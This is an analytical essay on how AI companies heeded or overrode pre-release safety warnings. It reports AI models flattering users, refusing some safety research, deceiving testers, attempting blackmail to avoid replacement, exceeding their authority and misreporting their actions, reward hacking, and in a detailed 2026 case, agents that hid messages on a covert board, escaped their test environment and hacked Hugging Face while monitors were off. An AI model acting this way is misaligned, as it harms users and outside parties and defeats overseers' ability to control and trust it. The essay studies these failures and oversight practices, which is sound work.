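| Interpretability can reveal hidden aims | March 2025 | Anthropic added it to pre-release audits | About six months | In-house experts, but audits still missed serious faults |
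| Penalising chains of thought can hide intentions | March 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic made it policy not to, then did so by accident | Policy within months; leaks found into 2026 | Cheap to check, but apparently nobody's job |
| Monitorability should inform releases | July 2025 | OpenAI measured it, published a fall and released Astra with more monitoring | Five months to the first tests | Waiting would have delayed a model that was otherwise better behaved |
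| Claude models refuse some safety research | Late 2025 | Anthropic rebalanced its training data | About five months | Simple fix once it knew the cause; UK AISI's role unclear |
| ChatGPT Agent had two security holes | September 2025 | OpenAI closed them | One business day after the report | Easy to demonstrate and check |
| Published safety benchmarks | Various | Unknown | Unknown | Li and colleagues' interviewees got little feedback |

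## Warnings before the release of AI models

Researchers had measured sycophancy more than two years before OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update because of it in April 2025. The research was public, OpenAI's staff had tried out the update before launch, and the company later explained in some detail why it went ahead. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct this decision more closely than most other release decisions at AI companies.

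### What researchers knew about flattery

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that a researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Anthropic told a model about a user's political or philosophical views, then asked for the model's own opinion. Models tended to give answers that matched the user's views, and larger models did this more.

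In a second study, in 2023, Anthropic researchers looked for the cause in preference models, which stand in for human raters during training. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), they collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains. The preference models often rated a well-written answer that agreed with the misconception above an accurate one that corrected it. This implied a warning that developers who give more weight to users' approval in training should expect more flattery.

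OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test that an update had to pass before release.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

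An invented example shows how this can happen. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.50. Four changes then each shift ten percentage points of weight from the main signal to user approval. A developer that tests each change separately will find nothing wrong, because any one of them leaves the candid answer well ahead, by 0.71 to 0.55. All four together reduce the main signal's weight to 40%, and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.62.

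Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to small groups of live users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, also looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

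The A/B tests were badly suited to catching flattery. They measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so a user's enjoyment of flattery counted as evidence of a better model, as it did in the new training signal.

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI employees talk to the new model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, sources told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may be compatible, since a complaint about gushing language is also a complaint about tone.

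OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update because of these subjective doubts, even though its measurements were favourable. It launched the update because users had liked the new version, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison agreed, and argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

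OpenAI therefore overrode the general warning that something was wrong. It may have overridden or missed the specific warning about sycophancy, depending on whether the people who approved the launch knew about the Slack discussion. Georgetown Law lists the approval process, and who was accountable for it, among its open questions.

The decision to release the update was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers object to updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped for every vague objection might release very little. But a delay would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had noticed a real fault but could not quantify it. A few days spent asking them what felt off might have been enough to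 identify the problem.

### A partial rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Complaints followed immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. It also endorsed another user's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

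The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Keeping it was a clearer case of overriding a warning than the original launch, because Altman had described the fault in public.

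The consequences of releasing HH are hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions, and nobody knows how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

### What OpenAI promised and did

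OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

In July 2025, Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made these changes. The company had published only general summaries and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) doubted that any quick fix would be enough, because fully addressing sycophancy would require bigger changes to how developers train models.

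The evidence for the promised tests is better. In August 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported a sycophancy test in which the new default model did nearly three times as well as GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and Stanford psychiatrists also compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns in long conversations. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had headings for mental health, hallucinations and deception, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may still have run the test, but outsiders will find that harder to check.

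The promise to block launches seems to have had some effect by September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done. The case doesn't show that flattery alone would stop a launch.

Commercial pressure had also returned by then. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after staff debated users' dependence on Replika, a companion app. Some employees argued at the time that adults should be free to choose, so the reversal may reflect a different view of users'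 rights as well as the pursuit of growth.

### Bing and Bard

Two older cases date from the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when Microsoft and Google were hurrying to respond. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft gave a first group of users access to a Bing search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The chatbot soon made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because it had found that long ones could confuse the model.

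In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a test version called Sydney was rude and had told the user that nobody would believe a report about it. Users met much the same hostility in February 2023. Microsoft later said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in 2020, using earlier models, so an engineer might have thought the complaint was out of date. There is no public evidence that anyone who approved the launch read the complaint, so Microsoft appears to have missed the warning.

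Google's leaders had much clearer warning about Bard, which the company released on 21 March 2023. Bloomberg reported in April that employees testing it had called it a pathological liar and said it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. In February, one employee had asked colleagues not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people saw.

According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led a team that reviewed Google's AI products, overruled a risk assessment that said Bard was not ready. Gennai said that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google overrode the warning in both accounts, but in Gennai's, senior leaders saw the objections first. They may have reasoned that people would not rely on a chatbot labelled as an experiment for dangerous tasks such as landing a plane.

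### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic received a far more explicit warning about Claude Opus 4. It had hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to examine an early version saved partway through training. In Apollo's tests, this version used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms.

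Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally", according to the system card Anthropic published with the finished model.

Anthropic's own staff had seen much the same behaviour. They attributed most of it to the snapshot being generally far too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, even planning terrorist attacks. This was partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training data. The company restored the data, made several more rounds of changes, and then judged the model about as cautious as earlier ones.

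Anthropic heeded the warning in the sense that it did not release the snapshot. Apollo's contribution is less clear, because Anthropic had found the problem independently and early snapshots are seldom finished products. The system card doesn't mention any delay to the May 2025 launch.

Anthropic also had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from its own automated audits of similar situations that the behaviour was roughly in line with that of other released models. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange to pay for such a test, receive that advice and not bring the testers back. The commenter also thought that companies that neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions deserve more criticism.

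A second test might have been worthwhile, since the final model still behaved badly in extreme situations. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learned that it was about to be replaced by a model with the same values and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Its only options in the scenario were blackmail and accepting replacement, so this figure does not predict its ordinary behaviour.

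### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to sell it to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company gave access only to a small number of partners, many of which maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. The partners could use the model to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

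Anthropic had also treated internal use as a release decision. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's alignment before making it widely available to staff on 24 February. This was a modest precaution, and Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it found some problems in its safety processes only after it had started using the model.

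The system card also states that the company's safety framework did not require the restriction, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic therefore acted on a finding that its written rules allowed it to set aside. The decision was good, but the rules are less reassuring, because a different chief executive could have released the model without breaking them.

The restriction on this level of ability lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said its improved safeguards were now robust enough, but admitted they were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic predicted that many competitors would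 have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without such safeguards.

Anthropic probably lost a good deal of revenue by keeping its best model off general sale for nine weeks, though the restriction also drew attention to how powerful the model was. Competitors would have caught up eventually, so the main benefit was that the partners had time to fix their software.

### OpenAI's limits and delays in 2026

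OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model to reach Critical. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted access to these tools after already slowing the model's release. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

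OpenAI's rating is the clearest case in which a developer's own threshold limited a release. The US government imposed an earlier restriction, on GPT-5.6 in June. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can still approve or reject safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

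Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but this had to be weighed against unauthorised behaviour. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done.

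Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or abandoned it. Beaumont calls it a delay, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relies on a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the launch. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, after customers had waited several weeks.

OpenAI may have had mixed motives. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been embarrassing that week, but the test results were also a good reason to stop.

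A smaller case from the autumn is better documented because the outside testers published their own account. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these dates:

- 26 October: OpenAI gave SecureBio, which studies biological risks, access to the model.
- 30 October: SecureBio reported that an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when OpenAI's separate classifiers were switched off.
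- 6 November: OpenAI supplied updated versions. The corrected variant refused every request in the test.
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.

Model variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout the testing, so the weakness SecureBio found was in a backup layer. OpenAI responded within a week, and SecureBio confirmed the result. Anthropic had not arranged a similar confirmation with Apollo for Claude Opus 4.

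### What the heeded warnings had in common

| Case | The warning | Number behind it | What opposed it | Cost of waiting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | A user's report of hostile replies | None | Race to answer ChatGPT | Losing an early lead | Apparently missed |
| Bard, 2023 | Staff reports of lies and dangerous advice | None made public | Race to answer ChatGPT | Falling further behind | Overridden |
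| GPT-4o update, 2025 | It "felt" slightly off | None | Good tests, happy users | Probably small | Overridden, then reversed |
| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Frequent deception and sabotage | Test results | Little, for an early snapshot | Probably small | Heeded |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | It could attack major software | Test results | Lost sales | Probably large | Heeded |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | It reached the Critical level for hacking | Test results | Customers' convenience | Moderate | Heeded with limits |
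| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | It exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | Two worse results | An October launch | Several weeks | Heeded |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Weak refusals in a backup layer | Test results | Little | About a week's work | Heeded |

Developers acted on every warning in the table that came with test results, but they did not act in time on any that rested only on people's impressions. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense because developers can compare a test result with the previous model's and repeat the test after a fix. An executive who hears only that a model feels wrong has no obvious way to tell whether a fix has worked.

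Measuring a problem doesn't guarantee that a developer will hold back a model. OpenAI measured a substantial fall in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra and released it with more monitoring. The overridden and missed cases are also older than nearly all the heeded ones, so timing may matter more than whether a warning included a measurement. By 2026, models were more capable, governments were paying attention, and failures such as GPT-4o's had already embarrassed developers.

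Cost alone does not explain how the developers responded to these warnings. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though a delay would have cost little, while Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview although its own rules did not require it to. The GPT-4o case looks more like organisational inertia, because the release process did not cover sycophancy and so nobody had to show that the update was free of it. The Mythos Preview case suggests that a sufficiently alarming finding can lead a developer to act despite the cost and without a rule requiring it. The possible harm was also far worse than that of a week of sycophantic responses, and Anthropic would probably have received some of the blame for a major cyberattack.

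### When the company writes the history

Most of the details about these decisions come from the companies that made them. OpenAI's post-mortem is unusually frank, and an admission that a launch was "the wrong call" deserves more trust than a claim of success. But OpenAI blames gaps in the tests more than the people who made the decision, whom it doesn't name. It also mentions usage patterns only as one of several measures, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by that April.

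The newspaper's account has weaknesses too. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously. They published the account after families had filed wrongful death lawsuits, and in hindsight employees may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were.

The cases of heeded warnings need at least as much caution, because Anthropic wrote the accounts of Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI supplied the explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra. The table probably also leaves out many warnings that companies set aside without visible harm.

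### The case for learning by release

OpenAI argues that no set of tests can predict every problem, and that real use reveals subtle or emerging ones, such as changes in tone. Arithmetic supports this for rare faults. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers who hold 500 conversations have about a 5% chance of seeing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If the company released a model with this fault to 1% of them and each had one conversation, the fault would appear about 500 times.

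Researchers have also corrected their expectations by studying real use. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied whether a lifelike voice made people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The voice made no difference, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. A small test group could easily have missed a problem that affects one user in 1,400.

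Learning from a model's release only works if somebody is looking for the problem. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for users in distress. The harm also has to be small enough to accept and easy enough to reverse. A company can restore an old chatbot in a day, but it can't undo an attack on a hospital's computers. OpenAI accepts this distinction, since it says it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch.

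The argument is a poor defence of the GPT-4o launch, because the fault was not rare and testers had already sensed that something was wrong. The release was also hardly gradual, since the update went from a small A/B test to everyone in two days. Mythos Preview comes closer to what defenders of gradual release describe, because a limited group used it under restrictions for nine weeks before the public got a model of the same class.

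## The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

An AI model can harm outsiders before its developer decides to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test left their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was meant to measure how well the models could hack while working as *agents*, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. This is the best-documented case of missed and overridden warnings at an AI company, because OpenAI published an account with dates, outside researchers studied some of the agents' records, and journalists saw internal emails.

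### The signals in order

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed. The newspaper dates the emails only to "months before" the intrusion. The other dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August.

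| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Two employees email executives about poor monitoring of tests | Executives put the release schedule first |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handle the July alert don't know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents in a hacking test and their message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
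| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and responders find an administrator-level break-in | Staff take the service offline and close the known gaps; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
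| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises another alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and, on 20 July, connects its agents to the attack |

The agents first succeeded in using the internet on 26 May, and the intrusion began 46 days later. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

### Where each warning stopped

The executives who answered the emails could have ordered more monitoring. They considered the request but put the schedule first, overriding the warning at the fourth of the five steps from finding to effect. The Times does not report that the two employees predicted a break-in, but the gap in monitoring they described turned out to matter. OpenAI already ran programs that read models' chains of thought during many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that these monitors were not running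 on the tests that led to the intrusion.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because by then the company had improved its monitors with the incident in mind.

The late-May observation stopped at the third step. Someone noticed the behaviour, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI has not explained why. The team may have reported it to the wrong people, or may have thought it was just a curiosity, in which case the warning had already failed at the second step.

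On 27 June, responders understood the situation more fully than anyone else at OpenAI would before the intrusion. They knew that agents were communicating without permission and using an internal service to move through the network. On-call staff considered this and overrode the warning, allowing the test to continue. The information also did not reach more senior staff, since the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later were unaware of the message board. Stanley Reinartz at NASA had likewise kept the Challenger dispute at his own level, but he knew how serious the objection was, while the on-call staff at OpenAI may not have understood how serious their warning was.

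OpenAI's response to the 5 July alert is harder to classify. Staff heeded it as a warning of a security fault by revoking credentials, blocking the routes they knew about and telling the software's developer about the flaw. They did not recognise it as a sign of misalignment. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but the models had not changed, and agents set up a new board within a day of the tests resuming. From then until 19 July, the failure was at the first step, because nobody was reading what the agents wrote about their own actions.

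### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI acknowledged in its public statement that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report published the same day uses "could have" instead, which is a weaker admission. The company also wrote that the incident should never have occurred.

Its most important admission for alignment research concerns training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. This is ordinary reward hacking, but it taught the model that breaking out of its workspace earns rewards. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during one training run behind the model that drove most of the intrusion, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents. Both trends were in the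 training records before the July tests began.

The test itself made matters worse, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to break the rules.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied to the employees in more general terms. He said that the company takes any safety report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but recognises that it needs to move faster. His reply appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times investigation. A company can take a report seriously and still override it, so the reply does not settle whether the executives had good reasons. According to the same account, two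 employees said that staff had for months raised concerns about testing, and that each time the company dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

### Pauses, monitors and the Astra delay

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July. Five days later, it ended all training and use of the unreleased model behind most of the intrusion. It also paused training of new models for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, and Fortune quoted the company as saying it had "incurred great cost". AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work that month.

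The intrusion was also one of two reasons OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release had slipped by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. On 7 August, OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because of the model's own hacking ability. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But its technical report describes another internal model, from the same family but with different later training, that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

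Executives had told the two employees that testing must keep pace with releases, and the lack of monitoring then helped delay a release. The executives couldn't have known this would happen, but keeping releases on schedule was also a reason to improve monitoring.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. After a severe alert, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule would make staff justify continuing, and a similar burden of proof helped Frances Kelsey delay thalidomide. The June responders had found a real cause for the alert, so they could not have called it false, although they might not have classed it as severe.

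The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The changes had a mixed record over the next two months. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August under the new requirements but held back some smaller experimental runs. In late September, it disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. A review then found earlier, unnoticed cases of unauthorised access. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The company was still willing to stop at considerable cost, but the protections meant to make stopping unnecessary had not worked as intended.

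### Anthropic and Meta

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after the intrusion, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Meta attributed its case to an independent testing company's mistake in setting up the test, which left the model with internet access, according to a news report on the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

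In April, Anthropic had disclosed an earlier case in which one of its researchers received an email from a Mythos model that was not supposed to be able to send one. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes this case and quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" at OpenAI too.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That is a strong claim, given that its models had also attacked real systems in testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 documented incidents in which agents from the major developers had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of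 tests or faked results. The count includes both minor and serious faults, but it suggests that the problem behind the intrusion was not limited to OpenAI.

### Security, alignment or organisation

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, sees a familiar security problem. She told Booth that the software environments developers use to isolate models are notoriously insecure, and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed off. Engineers who protect nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. If she is right, OpenAI needed better engineering more than new science. Meta's explanation of its own case is consistent with her view.

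A sealed environment would have prevented the harm without changing what the models were inclined to do. Some agents wrote in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Booth that the case was a wake-up call about losing control of powerful AI systems as well as about security. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent repeats as agents become more capable. The rewards OpenAI found in its training records are the best evidence for this view.

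About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part in the attack, and a few of the others refused in writing on ethical grounds. OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for customers, but people who test models without those protections are working with a much more dangerous version.

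Weak isolation let the agents out, and poor training made them more likely to try, but neither explains the decisions people made between late May and July. Staff had seen both problems before the intrusion, and the tests still continued. Five anonymous sources cited by AsiaOne say employees had been telling leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Those earlier warnings were different, since they were mostly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, but some of those employees came away with a similar impression that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

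The organisational failure had more than one cause. The executives' reply to the emails fits the cost explanation, since they cited the release schedule. The handling of the late-May observation looks more like organisational inertia, because OpenAI had a routine for security incidents but apparently no clear one for a model behaving oddly. If breakouts had become so common that staff just patched each one, the normalisation of deviance may also have contributed.

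### How much hindsight explains

OpenAI qualifies its concessions with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which may be a fair defence. On 27 June, responders saw signs of hacking from a test that asked models to hack, and such a test presumably produces many false alarms. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advice to continue was careless or a sensible policy that failed once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also said that the company underestimated its models, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

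Similar caution applies to the emails, because they became public only after the intrusion, and OpenAI may have received other complaints about its testing that were not followed by an incident.

The argument that the warning was clear only in hindsight is much weaker for the late-May observation. The agent was already reaching the internet against its rules, and this was evident without knowing what would happen in July. Anthropic had publicly described a comparable breakout the month before. OpenAI also had working monitors and needed only to extend them to another kind of work. That would have added 20% to running costs, which even a modest chance of a serious breakout might have justified.

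### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the limits on the three researchers' work. They had six days to review well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries, and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They received much fuller data only towards the end, and Greenblatt wrote that it greatly changed their understanding. They never had access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

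OpenAI also chose the period they could examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives it as 7–13 July, while Jackson and Ford say it began on 26 June. Either way, the period left out the late-May observation and everything after 13 July, including OpenAI's discovery of the attack.

Redwood Research states that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their task. It also credits OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and with bringing in outsiders while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. Some of the restrictions may have been due to how little time everyone had.

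The outsiders' findings are therefore much stronger on what the agents did than on what OpenAI's staff knew. Almost all public information about what the staff knew comes from the company or from anonymous employees. METR has since called for independent investigations with broader access, and a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general may eventually reveal more.

Outside auditors may also find access harder to get. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation. Korbak and Balesni had led the writing of the 2025 call to keep chains of thought readable. Korbak said that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not connect the dismissals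 with METR or the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three wrote that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

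## Audits of what AI companies promised and did

Even if a company denies auditors access, they can compare its public promises with its public conduct. The promises that matter most here are in safety frameworks, because a developer makes them before a safety finding exists. These promises are most useful when the finding comes at a bad time for the company, since that is when executives would otherwise be most tempted to set the finding aside.

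A company can also avoid keeping the promise without openly breaking it, either by writing the framework so loosely that almost any conduct satisfies it or by changing the framework before the finding arrives.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on each.

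The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (The results section of the paper prints 22.9%, but the scores it describes work out to 17%.)

Wang and colleagues awarded a point only when a company's own published documents showed that it had done what it promised, and they disregarded leaks and press reports. A zero therefore doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. A company with excellent security and no public description of it gets the same score as a company with no security. The researchers justify this rule on the grounds that the companies made these promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. Relying on company documents also lets each company control its own score.

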